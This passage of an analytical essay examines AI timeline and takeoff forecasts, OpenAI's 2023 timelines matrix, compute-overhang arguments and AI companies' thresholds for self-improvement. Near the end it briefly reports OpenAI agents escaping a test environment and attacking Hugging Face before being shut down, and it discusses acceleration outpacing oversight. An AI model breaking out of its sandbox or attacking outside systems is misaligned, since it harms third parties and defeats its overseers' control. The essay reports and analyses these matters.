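The question about the gap measures the time to superintelligence from weak AGI, not from the harder milestone. Adding its median of 28 months to the median date for weak AGI, September 2027, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Anyone who builds a schedule from the site's headline numbers will get this result, but it doesn't mean that any forecaster expects superintelligence to come first. Only 357 people had answered the question about the gap, against about 1,900 for general AI, and the sum of two medians isn't generally the median of the total.

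Manifold users have defined a fast takeoff differently. Manifold's *When will a fast take-off scenario occur?* requires a superintelligence to emerge and cause major social, political or environmental disruption within six months of AGI. Bostrom would call a six-month takeoff moderate. Traders put 42% on such a takeoff before 2030 and 76% on it coming later or never, which adds up to more than 100%.

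Another market on Manifold measures the time from the month when most voters in the AGI poll say that AGI exists to the month when most voters in a similar poll say that superintelligence exists. The result therefore depends on how quickly voters change their minds. If they were slow to accept that AGI had arrived but quick to call the next system superintelligent, the market would record a fast takeoff even though the technology had improved gradually.

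### Christiano's test

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff became a Metaculus forecasting question a month after he published it. The question, *Will there be a complete 4 year interval* (2018), uses nearly the same wording. It then helped spread the definition. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* calls the definition a common one and cites the Metaculus question as its example.

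About 220 forecasters gave a 57% chance that world output would double over a four-year period before it doubled in a single year. In a later version, Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), 45 forecasters gave a 61% chance.

Another question casts doubt on reading this as a 57% chance of a slow takeoff. WilliamKiely (2020), in *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*, asked only whether output would double over any four years before 2050, and 92 forecasters put the chance at 43%. Nearly every takeoff before 2050, slow or fast, would meet that condition, because an economy that doubles in one year has also doubled over four unless it shrank in the other three. The chance of a slow takeoff before 2050 should therefore be at most 43%.

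Part of the difference may come from having different forecasters. The likelier explanation is that people treated the first question as conditional, and gave the chance that a slow takeoff comes first if there is any takeoff at all. On that reading, the chance of a slow takeoff before 2050 is about

0.57 × 43% ≈ 25%

which is less than half the number on the page.

Another Metaculus question is about economic growth five years after AGI. The median forecast among its 35 forecasters was 7.4% a year, and the upper quartile was 11.6%. For the economy to double in four years, it would have to grow about 19% a year. Most of these forecasters apparently expect the economy to go at least five years after AGI without either a slow or a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

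### What researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led all four surveys. AI Impacts collected the latest responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers estimated when the chance of this would reach 50%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the dates, and AI Impacts gives the number of people who took part:

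| Survey | Respondents | Date for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The forecast wait fell from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that drop came from time passing, and the other 19 came from researchers moving their forecasts earlier, mostly between 2022 and 2023.

AI Impacts also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, and the 50% date in the 2024 survey was 2098. That is 56 years after the date researchers gave for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The gap is hard to understand because an occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports dates of 2047 and 2116 from the 2023 survey, a gap of 69 years. In the 2022 survey, the gap was over a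 century.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that respondents may imagine people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even when machines could do them better. That would explain why some jobs survive, but AI Impacts asked whether occupations could be automated, which doesn't depend on whether people want machines to do them. The article also suggests that respondents may not have thought about the questions carefully, which seems at least as likely. They may think of a list of benchmarks when they hear "every task" and of nurses and plumbers when they hear "every occupation".

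The label "high-level machine intelligence" has also had more than one definition. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had already used it in a survey from the early 2010s, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025), to mean a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Such a machine might fail at a third of professions and be mediocre at the rest, so adding their results to the table above as an earlier row would compare two very different machines.

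Researchers also gave about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once machines can do every task, according to 80,000 Hours. By then the first three steps of Good's argument would hold, so whether an explosion follows depends mostly on whether the returns are large enough. The forecast may also start too late. If automated AI research can set off an explosion, it could do so years before machines can do physical jobs such as repairing a boiler.

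Another weakness of these surveys is who answers them. AI Impacts wrote to nearly 20,000 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. 80,000 Hours doubts that AI researchers are especially good at this kind of forecast, since someone can write excellent papers about one type of algorithm without having studied how the whole field progresses.

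### A vote on whether AGI exists

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people forecast, runs a panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The definition, given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is demanding:

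- A commercially available system outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It does so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each.
- Running it costs at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

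Readers can easily overlook the "if". Multiplying the figures gives AGI a roughly 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50% later than 2050, probably by several years. A footnote in the same article describes AGI as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, which is a much higher standard than the 90th percentile. A reader who relied on the footnote would wrongly apply the 2050 date to that higher standard.

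Letting the panel vote avoids the problems with the Ferrari and Montezuma's Revenge tests, because panelists can use their judgement about odd cases. But the result is a forecast of opinions, and in an earlier survey the Forecasting Research Institute reported such forecasts as though they were probabilities of events. Suppose a forecaster expects a fifth of the panel to say in 2030 that AI progress has been rapid, but is certain that this fifth will be wrong. The forecaster would put the vote at 20% and the probability of rapid progress at zero. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* set out the problem, and the institute corrected its wording, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

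The same survey offered respondents three scenarios for 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid progress) and no way to reject all of them, which *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...* criticized. Even in the slow scenario, some homes had robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, and anyone who expected less than this by 2030 still had to choose "slow". In the discussion of the survey, a critic pointed out that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, though the Metaculus question set stricter conditions.

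The panel's short-range questions set checkable conditions, so forecasts can be compared with results. The institute asked about the length of software task that AI could complete 80% of the time, as measured by the research organisation METR. Experts expected this to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, AI had made roughly the progress that experts expected to take more than eight months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that benchmark scores also exceeded most panelists' near-term forecasts in an earlier survey.

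This is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late, though not a strong one, because AI has improved fastest at software tasks that a computer can mark, whereas the institute's definition of AGI includes every mainly non-physical occupation.

### Why the dates don't form a scale

The latest answers, side by side, cover seventy years:

| Source | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system can pass four tests | 2027 |
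| Metaculus | One system can pass harder tests and build a model car | 2030 |
| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of a panel agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation is fully automatable | 2098 |

The average is about 2050, but it isn't a forecast because it doesn't correspond to any event on the list. One person could hold all five views without contradiction, except perhaps those about tasks and occupations. Adding more questions, such as the one shown beside Metaculus's eight-year question, which had a median date of December 2040 for transformative AI, would only move the average.

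The order of the table also doesn't separate optimists from pessimists. The dates 2042 and 2098 come from the same survey, so the 56-year gap between them doesn't reflect a difference in optimism between two groups of researchers. An earlier date doesn't mean a more hopeful forecast either. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the date for high-level machine intelligence moved five years closer. According to Portfolio, the median chance that researchers gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10% over the same period.

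### What the questions leave out

Loss of control is difficult to turn into a scorable question. On Metaculus, 168 forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The average answer to AI Impacts' question, which also included permanent disempowerment and set no deadline, was 18.3%. Those differences explain part of the gap. But a forecaster who correctly predicts extinction will never receive any points, so the scoring gives nobody a reason to report a high probability honestly. AI Impacts' respondents had no score to protect, but nobody can check their answers either.

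Locality has nearly disappeared from forecasting and survey questions. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about how far ahead of its rivals the first group to develop AGI would be, but the closest questions on Metaculus are about who that group will be. Forecasters gave an 87% chance that it would be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it would be part of a government project.

FOOM was a claim about several things happening together, so even a good question about locality would not be enough to estimate its probability. Suppose forecasters gave a 25% chance that superintelligence would follow AGI within nine months, and a 20% chance that one project would be far ahead of all others. The chance of both is 5% if the two are independent, 20% if a large lead occurs only when progress is very fast, and zero if they never occur together. If Shulman was right that fast progress inside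 one project widens its lead, independence is a poor assumption. The questions forecasters have answered since 2008 don't give a probability for the combined event to compare with Hanson's estimate of under 1%, or the more than 10% he attributed to Yudkowsky.

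## How did "takeoff" and "timelines" enter AI companies' strategy statements?

On 24 February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published "Planning for AGI and beyond", a strategy statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to more powerful successors could be slow or fast. He added that many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" of this two-by-two matrix was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

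OpenAI had already used "timeline" in its ordinary sense in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, which said that "the timeline to AGI remains uncertain". By 2023 Altman was writing "timelines" in the plural and pairing them with takeoff speeds, as people on LessWrong did, but he defined neither term.

### What the matrix claimed

Altman thought AI developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came soon. He also thought the takeoff would be slower, because there would be less of a "compute overhang", a surplus of computer hardware. A slower takeoff would give people more time to adapt and to learn from real systems how to make them safe.

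He put it more strongly in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* reports that he called a slow takeoff with short timelines "the most likely good world" and said he and his colleagues had optimised the company to have the greatest impact in that world. He was "very afraid of the fast take-offs", and thought a slow one would be hard to get if timelines were long. He told a New York Times reporter to expect a "very slow takeoff". Someone who worked at OpenAI, answering a question about this on a forum, said that many colleagues were mistaken and would hopefully change their minds.

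The matrix passage seems to have been a side note. A copy that a reader posted on a forum has it both in the running text and among the notes. A text-only copy of OpenAI's page from June 2026 lacks the passage, but it also lacks the text of every other note. A March 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* still links to notes at the bottom of the page, and it carries a notice from October 2025 that only the details of OpenAI's structure are out of date. There is no sign that OpenAI withdrew the claim.

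In the main text, which OpenAI has kept, Altman called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", so he did not expect a jump. But he also wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own progress might cause major changes surprisingly quickly, and that even a transition that started slowly would probably be quick in its final stages. That kind of takeoff doesn't clearly fit either the "slow" or the "fast" column of the matrix. Altman also warned of an autocratic regime with a "decisive superintelligence lead". The text still covered speed, mechanism and locality, as the FOOM debate had, although Yudkowsky had feared any AI gaining a decisive lead and Altman's example was a dictatorship.

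Taken literally, the claim about the safest quadrant is hard to defend. If the takeoff is going to be equally slow either way, a later AGI is better, because people get just as much time during the takeoff and more time before it. Altman's reasons support a different claim, that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. Whether it is safer to hurry then depends on numbers nobody has. The table uses invented ones, and multiplies the chance of each kind of takeoff by the chance that it goes well:

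| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 70% × 80% | 30% × 30% | 65% |
| AGI late | 40% × 90% | 60% × 30% | 54% |

The safest quadrant here is a late AGI with a slow takeoff, with a 90% chance of survival, but hurrying gives better odds overall. If the extra years of research raise the chance of surviving a late but fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, the overall chance in the bottom row rises to 66%, and waiting becomes slightly better.

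One reader of the post tentatively preferred the opposite corner of the matrix, long timelines with a fast takeoff, because a slow takeoff gives economic competition longer to push companies into releasing unsafe systems. Another objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. A company like OpenAI has much more influence over when AGI arrives. In practice, the matrix was therefore an argument for moving quickly, which OpenAI already had commercial reasons to do, and several readers suspected that those reasons came before the argument.

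### How delay could make a takeoff faster

The argument about compute is the most original part of Altman's case, and he gave it half a sentence. Spelled out, it goes something like this:

1. To build AGI, developers need enough hardware and good enough methods.
2. Suppose they stop work on the methods for ten years. Chip makers carry on, because people still want chips for games, phones and films.
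3. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, it falls 32-fold in that time. A system that would have needed a $10 billion computer now needs one that costs about $310 million.
4. Somebody then finds the methods and builds the first AGI. Anyone who owns a $10 billion computer can run 32 copies of it at once, or perhaps one much more capable system.
5. Without the ten-year gap, the first AGI would have needed nearly the largest computer anyone could afford, and its successors would have had to wait for more chips.

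So a pause postpones the start of the takeoff but may shorten the takeoff once it starts.

The argument covers only one kind of long timeline. AGI might also come late because it is difficult, even if researchers work on it continuously with the best computers available. Then no surplus builds up, and AGI's late arrival is no particular reason to expect a fast takeoff. The matrix doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of "long timelines".

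One puzzled reader made the opposite argument. In early 2023 AI companies were spending far less on computing than the richest firms and governments could afford. If somebody had built AGI that year on a $100 million computer, the owner could probably have found $10 billion for a bigger one soon afterwards. On this view the overhang is largest when timelines are very short, and shrinks as spending approaches its limit. Which effect is bigger depends on how quickly budgets grow compared with how quickly chips get cheaper, and Altman's post contains no estimate of either rate.

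A version about software avoids some of these problems. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reconstructed it in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), though he said he was guessing at the company's reasoning. In his example, people could study and handle an AI with an IQ of 200, but not one with an IQ of 1,000. If researchers have already found the easy improvements in the methods, the first AI can reach the higher level only with far more hardware, which is slow to build and hard to hide. If not, the AI may find those improvements itself and reach that level quickly, without anyone noticing. By this argument, it is safer for people to find them first.

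This is a better argument than the one about hardware, because it explains why research, and not just spending, could make a takeoff slower. But it depends on easy improvements running out. If each discovery in machine learning leads to others, as Yudkowsky thought discoveries often do, more research now will bring AGI closer and leave the AI with just as much to discover.

### Altman's chips

In February 2024 newspapers reported that Altman was trying to raise as much as $7 trillion to build chip factories and the power supplies they need. Critics quickly objected that if a surplus of chips makes a takeoff fast and dangerous, someone who fears one should not want to make vastly more chips.

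Altman's defenders replied that an overhang is dangerous when hardware piles up before anyone knows how to use it for AI. If every new chip goes straight into an AI data centre, they argued, developers learn what each increase in scale does, and capabilities don't jump suddenly. One defender, who worked on AI hardware, added that AI chips suit particular designs and might not run a very different system well.

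The original argument still fails despite these two points. A chip used to answer customers' questions today can run copies of a new system tomorrow, so hardware in use is nearly as available as hardware in a warehouse. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank were building an 800-acre data centre complex in Texas. Altman said that everything OpenAI was building would still not be enough to meet demand for ChatGPT. Somebody could reassign the chips in these data centres. The point about specialised designs is stronger, but only if AGI needs an unfamiliar design, because today's chips would suit a larger version of today's systems.

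A critic of the defenders illustrated their mistake with two thought experiments. If a century of technical and intellectual progress happened tonight, AGI would arrive tomorrow and the takeoff would take about a day, so bringing AGI forward doesn't always slow the takeoff. If everyone on Earth instead hibernated for twenty years and then carried on from the same point, AGI would come twenty years later and the takeoff would be no faster. Bringing AGI forward can slow the takeoff only if something stays scarce while everything else advances quickly. In Altman's 2023 argument, the scarce thing was hardware, and a trillion-dollar chip-building programme would make it less scarce.

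The argument about overhangs could still be correct. OpenAI may have had a sound reason for one policy and then adopted another. Competition or demand for its products would be enough to explain the chip plans. But after 2024, the overhang is hard to cite as the reason for the company's pace.

### "Burning timeline"

Alexander compared OpenAI's post to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists ask as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. He explained that people who feared AI accused companies of "burning timeline". Here "timeline" means the time left before superintelligence, which a company can use up for everyone, rather than a forecast of when it will arrive. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for superintelligence from about 2043 to 2031, leaving safety researchers eight years instead of the twenty they had expected. Alexander thought the forecasters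 had probably overreacted but that the complaint was fair.

Anyone who argues for building AGI sooner has to show that the time gained later is worth more than the time lost now. Suppose that hurrying brings AGI forward by twelve years and lengthens the takeoff from one year to three. People lose twelve years of preparation and gain two years with systems that are close to dangerous, which is better only if a year during the takeoff is worth more than six of the earlier years. It might be, because early research may not apply to later systems. As Alexander says, researchers who studied industrial robot arms in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about controlling a language model, and people who study today's chatbots may likewise learn nothing useful about controlling superintelligence. A frightening but limited accident would also do more good five years before superintelligence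 than five months before it, because governments would have time to respond.

Alexander doubted that the exchange was possible. A lead helps a company later only if the company can keep it, and OpenAI's rivals had matched its language models within months. The safety researchers he talked to already had more than enough to study in existing systems. And the plan would work only if companies became cautious when the stakes and the profits were highest.

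He also noticed that Altman's case for a gradual transition didn't support OpenAI's pace. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release one system and wait for people to adjust before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. Some readers saw another inconsistency, since OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 treated the acceleration of AI development as something to reduce.

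### From a slow takeoff to a "faster" one

In January 2025 Altman said he thought a fast takeoff was more possible than he had a couple of years before. By "fast" he meant "a small number of years rather than a decade". That is a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's definitions and a soft one by Vinge's. Christiano's test can't be applied, because Altman mentioned no growth rates. Readers who remembered the FOOM debate, which was about a takeoff lasting hours or weeks, would have thought he meant something much more alarming.

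That same year OpenAI also described AGI as a continuous process, which the technology news site The Decoder called a significant change from the idea of a single dramatic moment. OpenAI now thought it had shown "outsized caution" in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, and blamed its old picture of AGI as a sudden event. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagreed. He said the company had released GPT-2 in stages, which was already the step-by-step approach it now recommended, and that this had been reasonable given what people knew at the time. The change from 2023 is also smaller than The Decoder suggests, because Altman had already described AGI as a point on a continuum that year.

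The 2025 account describes the arrival of AGI and doesn't directly address how quickly AI will improve afterwards. But it makes the matrix harder to apply. Altman had measured timelines up to the first AGI and takeoff from the first AGI onwards. If no particular system is the first AGI, someone has to choose where timelines end and takeoff begins.

OpenAI has defined AGI in several ways. In the Charter, it means highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In the 2023 post, it means systems "generally smarter than humans". The Decoder, citing a report in The Information, says the company's contract with Microsoft added a requirement of at least $100 billion in profit. Under that requirement, a price war between AI companies could delay AGI for years without making any system less capable.

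The Charter contains one timeline that outsiders could in principle check, because it gives a probability, a period and an event. OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Alexander welcomed the promise but asked who would decide what the chance was and what counted as AGI.

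In June 2025 Altman declared in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" that the takeoff had started, though he didn't claim that AGI already existed. By Bostrom's definition the announcement was early unless Altman thought that AI had reached roughly human level. World output was growing at about 3% a year, far too slowly to meet Christiano's definition. The statement makes most sense if "takeoff" means the whole period in which AI transforms the world, starting with the first visible effects. A takeoff in that sense could last for decades.

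The essay kept a small part of the old mechanism. As *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* explains, Altman pointed to scientists who were already more productive with AI, and called the use of AI in AI research a "larval" form of recursive self-improvement. "Larval" is fair, since people were still doing the research with AI as a tool. But this is then the same kind of loop as Sullivan's chips that help to design chips, and whether it leads to an intelligence explosion depends, as before, on the returns.

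Altman also lowered the bar for the end of the takeoff. In September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that in a couple of years AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own. He said this would start to feel like something "we could properly call superintelligence", in remarks quoted by Fortune. That is a much lower bar than Bostrom's, because an AI could make such a discovery in one field, such as protein chemistry, and still be worse than people at running a company or planning a war. Because Altman sets the start so early and the bar for the end so low, the length of his takeoff depends more on how he defines those two points than on the technology.

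In February 2026, Altman told an audience in New Delhi that "it's going to be a faster takeoff than I originally thought", and that this was stressful. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) places the remark at an event alongside India's AI summit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*, he said AGI was "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off", because OpenAI's internal models were speeding up its research. The future tense is odd for a takeoff that had started eight months earlier, though he may have meant the part still to come. He gave no duration, so the remark can't be placed in Bostrom's categories. It shows only that he had changed his mind since 2023, when he expected a "very slow takeoff".

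On the same visit he said that change would be slower than some people in the industry predicted because "societies always have more inertia", NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* (2026) reports. He made the same point that August in an interview described by the Israeli technology site CTech. He said he had expected much more disruption very quickly after GPT-4, with software businesses "up for grabs right away", but it had not happened.

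These remarks are consistent if the first is about capability and the others are about impact, the distinction Davidson had drawn. But if AI improves faster than expected and the economy responds more slowly, the world is more likely to reach extremely capable AI before output has doubled over any four-year period. That would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though Altman offered inertia as a reason to expect gentler change.

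By July 2026 Sam Altman had returned to the older word, "singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." A few days earlier, news had broken that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, thought this did not amount to a singularity, because the agents had been trying to finish a task people had given them, they had not set their own goals or shown that they could sustain themselves, and OpenAI had been able to shut them down.

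Jackson's test is at least specific. Altman's version is harder to pin down because, as Quiroz-Gutierrez observes, people could treat each new capability as another sign that the transformation has arrived. It also conflicts with Vinge's original idea, since someone whose models of the world no longer work has no basis for promising, as Altman did, that what comes next will be "hugely positive".

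### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, published "Core Views on AI Safety" less than two weeks after Altman's 2023 post. It put the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade at more than 10%. That is a reason to start preparing, but it does little to narrow down the most likely date, since people with median estimates of 2030 and 2060 could both agree with it.

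Altman had sorted possible futures by timing and speed, while Anthropic sorted them into optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases by how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. The value of a slow takeoff depends on that difficulty, which Altman's matrix leaves out. If safety is easy, even a quick takeoff may go well, and in the most pessimistic case a few extra years of takeoff won't help much.

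Anthropic shared OpenAI's belief that safety researchers need to work with highly capable models, but it drew a different conclusion about pace, writing that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. As evidence, it said it had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Altman's argument implies that such restraint might be a mistake if it leaves easy improvements for later. The two companies soon differed less in practice, since Anthropic began selling Claude in 2023 and went on to compete for the most capable model.

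Google DeepMind was the most precise of the companies. In "An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (April 2025), Rohin Shah and colleagues say which kind of AGI they have in mind, one that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. They also state what they assume about its arrival:

- Timelines are very uncertain, but powerful AI by 2030 is plausible.
- AI that automates research may accelerate further progress, possibly through a feedback loop. The companies' safety rules treat this possibility as a threshold to watch for.
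- Capabilities will not jump by a large amount as long as inputs, such as computing power and research effort, increase gradually.

Each of these can be true or false independently of the others. Altman's "slow takeoff" had combined at least the last two.

DeepMind's assumption of continuity rules out a model that is suddenly far more capable than a slightly smaller one, but it allows a takeoff that lasts weeks. If AI does more and more of the research, research effort might double in a year, then in a month, then in a day, and the last few steps would go by too quickly for anyone to test one system before the next exists.

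DeepMind's list of assumptions does not include locality. That is understandable because the paper is about technical methods, which a company can use whether or not it is ahead. But the time available for testing also depends on how close the nearest rival is, so a technical plan can fail for reasons these assumptions don't cover.

### How the words reached the companies

The people who developed the vocabulary had close ties to the people who ran the companies from the start. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog in 2015, some months before he helped found OpenAI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which funded Cotra's and Davidson's reports, promised OpenAI $30 million, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Christiano was working at OpenAI when he published "Takeoff Speeds" in 2018. Barnett took the term "continuous takeoff" from the Alignment Newsletter,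 which Shah founded, so DeepMind's careful treatment of continuity can be traced fairly directly to that newsletter.

Altman thanked Christiano and Karnofsky for reviewing drafts of the 2023 post, along with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, DeepMind's Allan Dafoe, and Nate Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute). People at rival companies and one of OpenAI's harshest critics therefore saw the wording before the public did.

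These connections make borrowing very likely, but they don't show who put "takeoff" into the post. It wasn't Soares, because the draft he read already contained Altman's sentence saying that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and Altman left it unchanged. Soares liked the idea in principle but doubted that OpenAI's plan to release one system after another and learn from each would do much towards "smoothing out a foom". The published post doesn't mention FOOM.

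## What replaced FOOM in the companies' safety rules?

The largest AI companies publish rules for what they will do when their models become dangerous. OpenAI's rules have a threshold for "AI Self-improvement", and Anthropic's have one for "Automated R&D". The companies' thresholds don't mention FOOM or a takeoff, but these two keep Good and Yudkowsky's idea that AI could improve AI. The companies also needed conditions that somebody could check, which neither writer had provided.

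The phrase "intelligence explosion" lasted a little longer. OpenAI (2023) warned in the first version of its rules that a model able to do AI research entirely on its own might set one off, but the thresholds in the current version don't use the phrase. People in the field still use the old words elsewhere. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, refers to "the next phase of the AI takeoff" in *Import AI 473*, an issue of his newsletter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project whose title says the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all.

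### Five times as fast, or twice as fast

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, High, if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the upper one, Critical, if it is "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)". OpenAI accepts either of two signs of this:

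- The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which OpenAI calls a leading indicator.
- The model brings about a whole generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, and the pace lasts for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator.

OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, OpenAI will have made more than a year's progress at the 2024 pace before it can confirm the second sign. The first sign could give an earlier warning, but it is harder to recognise. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks and that OpenAI never explains what would make a research scientist superhuman.

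Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, also offers two ways to reach its threshold. Either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or there is "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably comes from automating AI research. For the second, Anthropic requires all of the following:

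- AI capabilities as a whole improve twice as fast as Anthropic would have expected, and twice as fast as the best sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computers.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

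Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers triple both the computing power they use and the efficiency of their algorithms, so the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the scale would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

Anthropic has found the threshold hard to define. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, and readers asked whether that meant the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic (2026) answered that it meant the progress of AI. The difference is large if research has diminishing returns. For example, if progress rises with the square root of research effort, doubling researchers' productivity speeds up progress by only 41%, and doubling the rate of progress takes four times the effort.

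In July, Anthropic changed the threshold again to exclude cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose easy discoveries are running out and the pace would fall by half without AI, but AI tools keep it steady. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, but Anthropic doesn't count this because the trend might simply stay level. In its list of changes, Anthropic wrote that the threshold should capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

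The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework follows a similar pattern without the numbers. A model reaches one threshold if people have used it to accelerate AI development well beyond historical rates. It reaches another if it can fully automate, at roughly comparable cost, the work of any team at Google trying to improve AI.

Compared with the four claims that FOOM combined, the upper thresholds look like this:

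| | Speed | Discontinuity | Locality | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Five times the 2024 pace | No | No | AI does all AI research |
| Anthropic | Twice the earlier pace | In part | Not in the threshold | AI replaces the research staff, or causes the acceleration |
| Google DeepMind | Well above historical rates | In part | No | AI does a research team's work |

A smooth acceleration could eventually cross any of these thresholds. Anthropic and Google DeepMind come closest to testing for discontinuity because they compare progress with an earlier trend, but they look for a steeper trend, not a sudden jump in ability. OpenAI's reason for tracking self-improvement is closer to the old fear of FOOM. It wanted to watch for "a hard-to-track rapid acceleration in AI capabilities", which might outpace its ability to oversee them.

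### What a company does at the line

OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development when a model is rated Critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards. How much this restrains OpenAI depends on how quickly it can specify them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced the company's first Critical model, rated Critical for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. The same halting rule applies to cybersecurity, and OpenAI prepared the model for release with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said in August it was rewriting the whole framework, but no new version has turned up.

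OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has reached the line. The critic of its "red line" noted that outside groups had tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement. This is a serious weakness, because the lagging indicator depends on information about a company's internal research that outsiders don't have. A company moving five times as fast as its rivals also has a strong commercial reason to conclude that it hasn't reached the line.

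Anthropic has dropped its promise to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. An executive said such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that at the automated R&D threshold, Anthropic now commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public list of safety plans, which it calls ambitious but achievable.

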